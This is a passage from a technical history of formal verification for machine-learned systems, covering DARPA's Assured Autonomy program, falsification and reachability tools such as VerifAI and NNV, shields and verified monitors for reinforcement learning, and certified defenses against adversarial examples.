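Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Galois had partners at Purdue, Texas, Oregon State and Rice. The research institute SRI received $2.02 million, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. Berkeley's team brought VerifAI, one of the two tools from the 2016 proposal for verified AI, so the program directly funded work on that agenda.

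DARPA budgeted $15.7 million for the program in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). These amounts total $58.8 million. The 2018 budget was more than twice the total of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants.

Vanderbilt won its contract in April 2018 in a competition with 34 offers. HigherGov's record of the contract, *FA875018C0089*, lists an initial value of $7.2 million and a final value of $9.9 million, about a tenth of which came from pandemic relief funds. The end date moved from April 2022 to August 2024.

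### Results against the targets

In the taxiing test, Boeing's aircraft detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the camera's picture became noisy or somebody obscured it, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. Collins Aerospace introduced an artificial defect into a learned component, and its monitor intervened to keep the system safe. These demonstrations show that a monitor can catch a problem its designers prepared for. DARPA does not report how many runs the teams made or how often the monitors failed, both of which are needed to estimate reliability.

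HRL Laboratories used a verified learning method to sort lidar points into ground and obstacles on the Army vehicle. The task suits formal methods because whether a point belongs to the ground is mostly a matter of geometry, unlike whether a picture shows a pedestrian. DARPA reports "significant performance improvements" over an existing system but gives no numbers. The undersea vehicle needed much less time and energy for its mission than before, which is evidence of better performance, not greater safety. Neema acknowledged that "important work" remained before anybody could deploy the technologies, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

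The 2020 update gives no figures for the measures in Neema's table, such as state dimensions, monitoring overhead, conditional evidence and trials saved. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later DARPA presentation, lists a toolbox, publications, workshops and a neural network verification competition, apparently VNN-COMP, but no scores. Neema had asked bidders to propose metrics specific to their own approaches, so a common score may never have existed. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the tools reached 100 dimensions or whether an assurance case with 1,000 items of conditional evidence ever ran on a vehicle.

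The software is public. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has eight entries under formal verification and one under assurance arguments, although some of the integrated tools may also help with such arguments.

DARPA gave its own assessment in June 2022, in its call for proposals for a successor program, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). It credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools that explore a system's behavior comprehensively, monitors that detect when learned components deviate from expectations, strategies for recovery, and a framework for assurance cases. But it also described two limitations:

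- The tools found defects in learned components faster, but engineers could repair them only by retraining, which might not remove the defect.
- Monitors and fallbacks kept the vehicle safe, but brittle learned components triggered the fallback so often that the vehicle could fail its mission.

More monitors can make this problem worse. If 1,000 items of conditional evidence each had a monitor that raised a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle would have a false alarm about every hour. Few people would use a car that stopped every hour for no reason, even if it were safe. To reduce the alarms, engineers would have to loosen the monitors, which weakens the assurance, or improve the learned components. DARPA chose to work on the components.

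### Which concrete problems the program covered

Two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appear in Neema's plan almost unchanged. The monitors that compare the operating environment with the training data address distributional shift, and the aircraft that stopped when its camera failed is a simple example. Neema's "safety-aware learning" corresponds to safe exploration. The tools portal includes Revel, which puts a "shield" around a reinforcement learning agent and guarantees its safety during training, much as Amodei and colleagues wanted for their cleaning robot.

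Neema's plan does not address reward design. The verifier receives a specification Φ, and none of the research challenges he listed concerns how to check whether Φ expresses what people want. This omission was reasonable for collision avoidance, where Φ mostly concerns distances, but it would matter more for the imaginary ship, which learns to pursue another vessel. If the ship is rewarded for staying close, it might learn to harass the other vessel or cross fishing nets while obeying every collision rule. A monitor that enforces Φ would prevent a collision but allow these other behaviors.

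The program also left out the oversight problem raised by Amodei and colleagues, which was how a system could learn the right behavior from a small amount of human feedback. DARPA did want to save human attention, but mainly so that operators could supervise less. Engineers would give the vehicles their safety rules in advance, and a person would still choose the mission.

DARPA addressed deliberate attacks on learned models mostly through another program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which appears beside Assured Autonomy in the DARPA slides *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (2021). GARD's aims included defenses against malicious inputs and poisoned training data.

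### What DARPA funded next

Neema also conceived ANSR, the successor program, before he left DARPA in September 2022. William Martin was leading Assured Autonomy by May of that year, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a listing by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

ANSR was meant to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and facts. DARPA suspected that networks are brittle partly because they lack background knowledge and treat each input as unrelated to the last. If a network detects a pedestrian in three consecutive video frames, misses her in the fourth and detects her again in the fifth, a rule that people do not vanish for a thirtieth of a second would let the system infer that she was there in the fourth. Such a rule is also easier to verify than a network's weights. As early evidence, DARPA cited a system that learned to drive by writing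 a small, readable program and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment, and another that used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were.

DARPA called the industry's trend toward models with hundreds of billions of parameters unsustainable because of the computation and data they need. This was the weak point in its argument, because developers have continued in that direction anyway. Its other objection, that military vehicles often have little data and no access to large data centers, does not depend on how the industry develops.

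DARPA planned to start ANSR in January 2023, with phases of the same length as Assured Autonomy's. Its test mission was to survey a crowded city without a remote pilot. The vehicle would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, with a person supervising its use. DARPA no longer expected a proof for every situation. Researchers were to map an "assured region", where the system provably meets its specification, and estimate the risk outside it. Assured Autonomy's published plan had not included a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, but DARPA planned one for ANSR to test the assurance claims with altered scenes. The goal was to keep the resulting loss of performance below 5%.

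The Information Innovation Office had also requested proposals for DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021). Its later office-wide call, with proposals due in November 2025, listed trustworthy AI as one of four research areas, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers approach industry for artificial intelligence (AI), secure computing, and cyber*.

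## Testing and guarding whole systems that learn, 2017 to 2020

Many of the researchers whom Assured Autonomy funded set a requirement for the whole vehicle and treated the neural network as one of its parts, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had proposed, instead of trying to write a specification for the network itself. Some used simulators to search for runs that broke the requirement, and others computed every state a vehicle could reach. A third group placed a small program between the learned controller and the machine to block unsafe actions.

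### A score for how close a run comes to failure

Falsification is a search, usually in a simulator, for a run that violates the specification Φ. For requirements in temporal logic, the robustness score guides the search. The score is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin by which the run does so.

Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 m away from a pedestrian, and the simulator records distances of 5, 3.5, 2.4 and 4 m. The margins are 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 2 m. For an "always" requirement the worst moment counts, so the score is the smallest margin:

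ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2) = 0.4

The search program then has the pedestrian set off half a second earlier, and the smallest distance falls to 2.1 m, a score of 0.1. Setting off another half second earlier reduces the distance to 1.7 m and the score to −0.3, so the program has found a counterexample. A requirement that something happens "at some time" needs to be met at only one moment, so its score is the largest margin at any moment.

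This works only if the score falls gradually. If a network detects pedestrians in gray coats but not in black ones, the score may stay at 3 until the coat is black and then drop suddenly.

### Scenic and VerifAI

The Berkeley group created Scenic, a programming language for specifying which scenes the simulator may produce. An engineer uses it to describe where objects may be, how likely each arrangement is and which constraints must hold. Like control improvisation, Scenic produces test data that is random within limits.

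*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) includes a short Scenic program for a real accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. A driver turning left hit a self-driving car going straight through an intersection, and two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The program puts both cars in their lanes, a stopped car between them with up to half a meter of sideways variation, and another stopped car 5 to 8 meters behind that one. Each run produces a slightly different version of the accident, so the researchers could work out how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the self-driving car.

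VerifAI is a toolkit that works with Scenic. It sends a scene to a simulator, receives the resulting run, computes the robustness score and chooses another scene. It doesn't analyze the internals of the car's software, so the size of the neural network does not matter. It searches a semantic feature space, made up of properties such as position and color. Some of its search methods spread the scenes randomly or evenly, without using earlier results. Others use the scores to choose new scenes. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs many scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores and draws most of the next batch from similar ones.

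In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a disabled car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car changed lanes when they were less than 15 m away. VerifAI could vary the objects' positions, the moving car's speed and reaction time, and the disabled car's color, so the researchers did not need to suspect a particular color in advance. It found that the network did not detect the cones if the disabled car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the cars collided.

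### The taxiing aircraft

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy. A camera on the right wing faces the runway ahead. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-written controller turns these two estimates into a steering command. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline.

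In most tests the aircraft started up to 8 m from the line, so the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. To score a run, VerifAI finds the smallest margin, which is 1.5 m minus the distance from the line, after each possible arrival time and takes the largest of these values. If the aircraft starts 8 m away and its greatest distance from the line from the tenth second on is 1.2 m, the score is 0.3.

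The Scenic program varied six quantities: two coordinates for the starting position, the heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. A flight simulator generated the images and simulated the aircraft's motion. Boeing at first withheld which images it had trained the network on, so the Berkeley researchers did not know where the training data had gaps.

Failures were easy to find. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Plots of the scores showed three patterns:

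- In the early morning, when the light was dim, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- About 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear, it veered off the runway.
- On clear afternoons it did worse than on cloudy ones. From shortly after noon the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and clouds made it much fainter.

To test the explanation for the third pattern, the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network had caused all the failures.

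They retrained the network on new pictures from Scenic, with training sets of the same size as before.

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the failures that depended on clouds and time of day. The network that did best at the crossing usually kept the aircraft on the runway there but still let it stray by several meters, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Counterexamples did not always help. When the researchers continued training the 82% network with more pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%.

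Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. The improvement may be smaller outside the simulator, because the test scenes came from the same program as most of the new training pictures. Even 4,000 runs without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.08% for scenes generated by this program. The related *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took Scenic-based tests from simulation to the real world.

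### Bounding every state a system can reach

Reachability analysis, unlike falsification, can prove that no failure exists. It begins with the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set certain to contain every state the system can be in one step later, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, Φ holds for every run from those starting states, up to the last step computed. Verisig, Sherlock and NNV do this for systems controlled by neural networks.

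The main difficulty is that small errors accumulate, because the network's output changes the state, which is the network's next input. Suppose an aircraft is between 0.8 and 1 m to the right of the centerline, and in each step the network steers it halfway back. After one step it is between 0.4 and 0.5 m away. A tool that tracks only ranges subtracts a correction of between 0.4 and 0.5 m from a position between 0.8 and 1 m. It gets a range from 0.3 to 0.6 m, because it allows for an aircraft at 0.8 m receiving the correction for an aircraft at 1 m. The range gets 50% wider in every step. After ten steps it is more than 11 m wide, although the real aircraft is within a millimeter of the line.

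Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, reduce this problem with star sets, which describe the states and the network's commands in terms of the same variables, so the tool can track which command belongs to which state. They tested it on a cruise control whose neural network has five layers of 20 units. The car travels at about 30 m/s, some 60 m behind another car that suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 seconds it must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel. NNV proved in about 10 seconds that the distance was always sufficient when the car ahead started at between 29 and 30 m/s. The system was unsafe when that car started below 27 m/s.

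Those results came from a simplified model of the cars' motion. When Tran and colleagues added a small friction term, which lowers a car's acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s² at 30 m/s, the system became unsafe for every initial speed they tried. These were real failures of the second model, since NNV reports "unsafe" only after it finds a concrete run that violates the requirement. The network had been trained in the simplified model, and a proof about that model did not hold for a slightly more realistic one.

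Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, analyzed the network and the machine together in a different way. They used networks with the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of the ReLU. The function g(t) = σ(zt) goes from 0.5 at t = 0 to σ(z) at t = 1, changing at the rate z·g·(1 − g). Each layer of the network can therefore be described as one unit of time in a physical process that follows this equation, so an existing tool for analyzing physical motion can handle the whole system.

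Ivanov and colleagues first tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task. A car too weak to climb a hill directly has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses some for using power. Researchers usually consider the task solved when a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Verisig proved that a network with two hidden layers of 16 units scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4. The proof took about three hours of computing. Verisig could not prove this for starts between −0.6 and −0.59, and Ivanov and colleagues found that the car scored only 88 from −0.6. An average over random starts could easily have hidden this weakness.

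In a second test, a small drone had to follow a planned path between obstacles. Verisig proved that the drone, starting anywhere in a square 10 cm wide, stays within 0.32 m of its plan for 30 steps. The network had two layers of 20 units, and the proof took about seven and a half hours.

These networks take a few numbers as input, such as speed and position, whereas TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes pictures. A similar proof for TaxiNet would need a description of every picture the camera could take from every position. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, which used TaxiNet as its test case, avoided this problem by replacing the network with an assumption. The paper also notes that the whole system can reach an unsafe state even when the network's outputs stay within a safe range.

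### How a shield replaces an unsafe action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues let an agent learn freely but check each action before the machine carries it out. Their main example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 liters. The agent opens and closes a valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds.

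Engineers supply these requirements and a rough model of the tank, in which an open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second and 0 to 1 liter per second flows out. A program treats controlling the tank as a game against an opponent who can choose any flow the model allows. It computes the safe states, from which the controller can meet the requirements whatever the opponent does. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds at 2 liters per second would add 6 liters and bring a tank at 93 liters to 99.

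With the tank at 95 liters and the valve closed, the shield works as follows:

1. The agent chooses "open", perhaps because it is trying out a new action.
2. The shield checks the worst case. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 101 liters, so "open" is unsafe.
3. The shield sends "stay closed" to the valve instead.
4. The valve stays closed, and the agent receives the reward for what actually happened.
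5. The agent updates its estimates. Its designer can either penalize "open" or give it the same reward as the replacement.

Neither option in step 5 guarantees that the agent will stop choosing "open", so the shield has to stay in place after training. In another version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.

The program computed this shield in less than a second. The amount of computation depends on the requirements and the rough model, but not on the size of the agent's neural network. In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while one with a shield never hit a wall and also learned faster. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game, a shield made sure that a submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. The agent had only the picture on the screen, but the shield got the depth and the oxygen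 level directly from the simulator. On a real road, a shield would depend on a perception system for its readings.

The guarantee holds only as long as the plant behaves as the model assumes. If a new pipe delivers 3 liters per second, the shield will still let the valve open at 93 liters, and three seconds later the tank may have received 102. The program that computes the shield makes this worse by counting any state that the model rules out as a win for the controller, so once the shield detects such a state, it permits every action. This is logically consistent, because nothing was proved about such states, but a real plant would need an alarm and a fallback.

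### Monitors derived from a proof

In their 2018 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer used a theorem prover to protect a learning agent. Platzer's 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute partly funded the work, and the paper lists "AI Safety" among its keywords. The method starts with a machine-checked proof that a set of permitted actions keeps a vehicle safe, given its equations of motion. The software derives two monitors from this proof. The controller monitor checks whether an action is permitted, and the model monitor checks whether the vehicle has moved as the equations predict.

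At every step, the model monitor first compares the last movement with the equations. If they agree, the agent chooses among the permitted actions. For example, if the equations assume that braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second, a car that brakes from 20 m/s should be moving at 12 m/s after one second. If the measured speed is 15 m/s, the road is probably wet, and the model monitor reports a mismatch. The agent may then take any action, including accelerating. Fulton and Platzer argue that restrictions derived from a wrong model no longer justify ruling anything out. The Simplex technique is more cautious because it hands control to a simple backup.

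Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple cruise control, from 12,848 starting situations. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored agent never crashed, while an ordinary agent crashed in 10,492 of the situations. The ordinary agent had clearly not learned the task, so the comparison makes the method look better than it should. The monitored agent was safe mainly because it did little of its job. It fell too far behind the car ahead in 12,375 situations and followed it steadily in only 473. They write that their method falls behind less often, but their table shows the opposite.

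They also deliberately made the model wrong by changing the distance between the cars at random with a probability of 5%. The agent then crashed in three to seven of the starting situations. At a probability of 50%, it crashed in 41, or in 34 if the designers rewarded it for returning to conditions that fit the model. No proof covers these results, but they suggest that a partly wrong model still helps.

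*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses several candidate models instead of one. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate when observations contradict it. For example, a car that does not know whether the road is dry or wet would drive at 17.6 m/s or less, so that it could stop within 40 m on either. If it brakes briefly and slows at 8 m/s², it can discard the wet-road model and go faster. One version of the algorithm chooses safe actions to help tell the candidates apart.

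Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if one of the initial candidate models is accurate. In a cruise control test with an unknown error in the acceleration, the agent had no crashes during 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method. But on an icy road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 m/s², and it would need about 86 m to stop from 17.6 m/s. The proof does not apply in that case because neither candidate describes ice.

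### Penalties and constrained training

Safe exploration was also one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and learning researchers mostly approached it through training. The simplest method is to penalize unsafe outcomes. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by taking a corner fast, with a 1 in 200 chance of a crash that loses it 100 points. Crashes lose it half a point on average, so it will learn to take the corner fast. With a penalty above 200 points, it will learn to slow down, but it must still crash a few times to learn how likely crashes are. Large penalties can also interfere with learning. In a small maze-like test by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent with a large penalty and no shield never reached the reward that the shielded agent achieved.

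In constrained training, an agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping a separate safety measure, such as the expected number of crashes per trip, below a limit. Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published a leading method, Constrained Policy Optimization, in 2017. According to Fulton and Platzer, this method guarantees that an agent nearly satisfies the constraints while it learns. They also discuss its forerunner, Trust Region Policy Optimization, which treats safety as steady improvement, a much weaker notion.

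These methods do not need a model of the world, which helps when nobody has one. A shield or a verified monitor covers every run, but only if its model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that needing a model is the main drawback of shields, but argue that it is unavoidable because otherwise "there is no way to know which actions are allowed". A learning agent can find out by trial and error, but only by sometimes taking unsafe actions.

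| Method | What it assumes | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | The simulator resembles the real world | Failures to study; finding none proves nothing |
| Reachability analysis | The equations of motion are right, and the network is small | Proof for all listed starting states, for a limited time |
| Shield | The rough model includes everything the surroundings can do, and the shield gets correct readings | No violations during training or use |
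| Verified monitors | The equations, or one of several candidates, are accurate | No violations during training or use |
| Penalties | Failures during training are affordable | Usually fewer failures, without a guarantee |
| Constrained training | Designers can measure the cost and accept some of it | An average cost close to the limit |

Engineers can combine these approaches, for instance by training an agent with constraints and running it behind a shield. But Alshiekh and colleagues described the research on safety in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as "two complementing yet mostly isolated views". The two fields shared software more easily. Researchers tested VerifAI, Verisig, shielding and the 2018 monitors in OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice tasks from a leading machine learning laboratory.

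### Later work

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "formally constrained reinforcement learning" for methods that combine proof with trial-and-error learning, including shields and Fulton and Platzer's monitors. Among later papers on shields, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines them with verification, while *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) aim for shields that can adapt to changing conditions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on shields alongside papers on training language models.

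NNV is now in its third version and took part in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it can now analyze networks that process videos or graphs, and the effect of changes in a network's weights. For larger networks, its developers have added a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses sample data to set error bounds. This method scales better than star sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

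## Machine learning researchers take up proof, 2017 to 2019

Formal methods researchers designed most of the shields and monitors for learning agents, but machine learning researchers took up proof themselves to deal with adversarial examples. From late 2017 they used ideas from verification tools to train image classifiers that provably withstand small changes to a picture. The two fields also held joint meetings in these years, and the work on adversarial examples became the clearest case of cooperation between them.

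### Seminars at Dagstuhl and a summit in Oxford

Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, hosted the research seminar *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* from August 27 to September 1, 2017. The organizers were Seshia and Susmit Jha of SRI, from formal methods, and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin, from machine learning. The organizers wrote that their communities had "rarely intersected", because one worked on learning from data and the other on proving that systems were correct.

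About 40 people attended the Dagstuhl seminar. They heard tutorials, including half a day on formal methods for machine learning researchers, and the organizers changed the seating at every meal so that each table had roughly equal numbers from both fields. Three of the nine sessions dealt with the safety of learned systems, covering safe learning-based control, adversarial analysis and repair, and deep learning and verification. Others dealt with applying machine learning to formal methods, such as using it to guide theorem provers. One participant later told the organizers that the seminar had led him to start a research project. In their report, *Machine Learning and Formal Methods (Dagstuhl Seminar 17351)*, Seshia, Zhu and colleagues (2018) credit the week with creating new links between the communities.

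Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* covers a second seminar, from March 18 to 23, 2018. Three organizers were verification researchers: Nils Jansen of Radboud University, Joost-Pieter Katoen of RWTH Aachen and Jan Kretinsky of the Technical University of Munich. The fourth was Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Most of the 41 listed participants also worked on verification. They agreed on eight challenges:

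- verifying the safety of deep neural networks;
- using machine learning to write and analyze programs;
- representing strategies and controllers;
- explaining the decisions of AI systems;
- using machine learning to plan motion;
- giving guarantees for reinforcement learning;
- exploiting weaknesses in reinforcement learning;
- social and legal issues.

The organizers had also asked what formal verification means when the model of a system is poorly defined and keeps changing, the difficulty Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had described under environment modeling.

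The Oxford summit, on July 13, 2018, was part of a large gathering of logic conferences. Marta Kwiatkowska, whose Oxford group had built the DLV verifier, advertised the summit that January in a talk titled *Looking to the future on… Logic and Learning* (Kwiatkowska, 2018). She listed precision and soundness under logic and "No guarantees!" under deep learning, and added "Different cultures!" Her list of speakers included the logician Moshe Vardi, Kohli, Stuart Russell, and Christian Szegedy of Google, who had led the 2013 work on adversarial examples.

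The program of the Summit on Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods, held at FLoC 2018 on July 13, included Fulton and Platzer's monitors for learning agents, a verifier from ETH Zurich, and a review of opportunities for the two communities to collaborate. In a talk on provably beneficial AI, the speaker proposed building systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. This aim is much broader than stable image classification, and the summit's other technical talks on neural network safety were mostly about adversarial examples.

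Smaller events followed the same pattern. The first workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems with learned components, listed in CPS-VO's *FOMLAS 2018*, took place in Thessaloniki in April 2018. In 2019 M. Pawan Kumar, who works on optimization for computer vision and machine learning, taught the tutorial *Neural Network Verification* at the VMCAI verification school.

### Why trained defenses kept breaking

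Machine learning researchers had a practical reason to want proofs. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, then returns any pixel that has passed the permitted limit to that limit. In adversarial training, developers run such an attack during training and teach the network to classify the resulting pictures correctly.

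If the attack fails, the network may be robust, or the attack may have missed the adversarial examples. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives the picture. Almost all tiny changes leave the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

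Defenses repeatedly failed in this way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defenses that three follow-up studies found weaker than reported. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) notes that attackers broke many of the defenses submitted to one leading conference before its reviewers had finished.

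Even a strong attack can miss an error in a small network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues attacked one picture of a handwritten 8 with 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2.

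An attack can therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, while a proof gives an upper bound. Reluplex and similar verifiers can produce such proofs but are too slow to use during training. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training pictures. If training made 100 passes through them and the verifier needed one second per picture on each pass, the checks alone would take 69 days.

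### Bounds that a network can train on

Wong and Kolter gave up exactness for speed. For each image, they considered all the outputs the network can produce when each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most ε. This set has a complicated shape, so they replaced it with a simpler set that contains it. This keeps their proofs sound but leaves some robust networks without a proof.

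To build the larger set, they loosen each ReLU. If its input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. In the two-ReLU network that Reluplex's method could prove correct, z runs from −1 to 1, so h is at most (z + 1)/2, which gives h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x. A mixed-integer solver uses the same bounds before it splits any cases. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same triangle in his verifier PLANET, as one step in an exact search. Ehlers attended the 2018 Dagstuhl seminar.

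Finding the worst output in the larger set is a linear programming problem with a variable for every unit, which would still be too slow to solve for every picture. Wong and Kolter avoid solving it by using a property called duality. Adding valid inequalities always gives a valid bound, so a poor choice of inequalities makes the bound looser but never false. In the small network, for example, the triangle's bounds add up to y ≤ 1, while plain ranges give the looser bound y ≤ 2. Wong and Kolter choose the inequalities by a fixed rule. Once they know the range of every ReLU's input, they can compute the final bound in a single backward pass, much like the one that ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

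Training then minimizes this bound, so the network learns to classify the pictures and to be easy to prove robust at the same time. The results for handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, which lets every pixel change by 25 of 255 brightness levels, show how much this matters:

| Error rate on test pictures | Ordinary training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 1.07% | 1.80% |
| Pictures changed by PGD | 81.68% | 4.11% |
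| Highest error rate that the proof allows | 100% | 5.82% |

The second network's error rate under the worst possible attack within the pixel limit is between 4.11% and 5.82%. The method could not certify any test pictures for the ordinary network, so this kind of proof generally works only if developers train the network for it.

The training took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Computing the bounds takes one calculation for every number in the input picture, and more for the hidden units. Wong and Kolter call this "completely infeasible" for large photographs. A DARPA Young Faculty Award supported their work.

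*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced another relaxation at about the same time, with the stated aim of ending the arms race between attackers and defenders. Jacob Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so a researcher from the learning-centered agenda was now producing proofs. The paper proves that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 cannot raise the error rate on handwritten digits above 35%. Its method covers networks with one hidden layer. When Wong and Kolter tried their own method on networks of that size, they could guarantee a lower maximum error under attack, but the networks made more mistakes on unchanged pictures. They suggested combining the two methods.

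The method uses a semidefinite relaxation, a type of bound that can also track products of pairs of variables. These products can describe a ReLU exactly. For an input z, the output h is at least 0 and at least z, and h(h − z) = 0, so h must equal either 0 or z. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and adds conditions that all true products satisfy. Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended the approach to all ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They reported useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained for their method, on which earlier relaxations tended to be loose.

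### Interval bounds and AI2

Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich started from software verification. It built AI2 using abstract interpretation, a technique that follows a simplified set of possible values through a program, where the set always includes every value that can occur. AI2 treats a neural network as a program. According to the summary in the FLoC 2018 conference program, it handles ReLU layers, max pooling (a step that keeps the largest of several neighboring values) and convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image.

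The accuracy of such a tool depends on how it describes the sets. Shapes that record how several units depend on the same input, such as the star sets in NNV, give tighter bounds than a separate range for each unit, but they take more time and memory to compute.

The ETH group also began to train networks with these shapes. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind took up the idea using the simplest description, interval bounds, although these are usually very loose. Four of their paper's nine authors (Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Rudy Bunel, Jonathan Uesato and Kohli) had been at the Dagstuhl seminar seven months earlier.

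Suppose a network scores a picture for "pedestrian" and "empty road" and picks the label with the higher score. When the pixels change within the limit, the interval bounds might place the pedestrian score between 2 and 4 and the empty road score between 1 and 3. In the worst case, "pedestrian" scores 2 and "empty road" scores 3, so there is no proof that the answer stays "pedestrian". The training procedure penalizes the network for these worst-case scores as well as for mistakes on the unchanged picture. If training moves the bounds to 3 to 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 to 2 for "empty road", then provably no pixel change within the limit can alter the answer.

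The method was hard to get working. Gowal and colleagues had to start with ε at zero and raise it slowly, and gradually give the worst-case scores more weight until they counted as much as the ordinary ones. The network then adapted to the bounds. At ε = 0.3 on handwritten digits, interval bounds alone certified 91.8% of test pictures, and a mixed-integer solver raised this only to 92.0%. For a small network, one pass through the training pictures took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 2 minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

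Gowal and colleagues concluded that tight guarantees do not require tight relaxations. Their tests mostly supported this, but on small color photographs with a limit of 2/255, the later version of Wong and Kolter's method did better.

### DeepMind's verification work

Kohli's team at DeepMind worked on robustness as one case of a more general task, which Gowal and colleagues call "specification-driven ML". They write a specification as

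cᵀz + d ≤ 0 for every input in a given set

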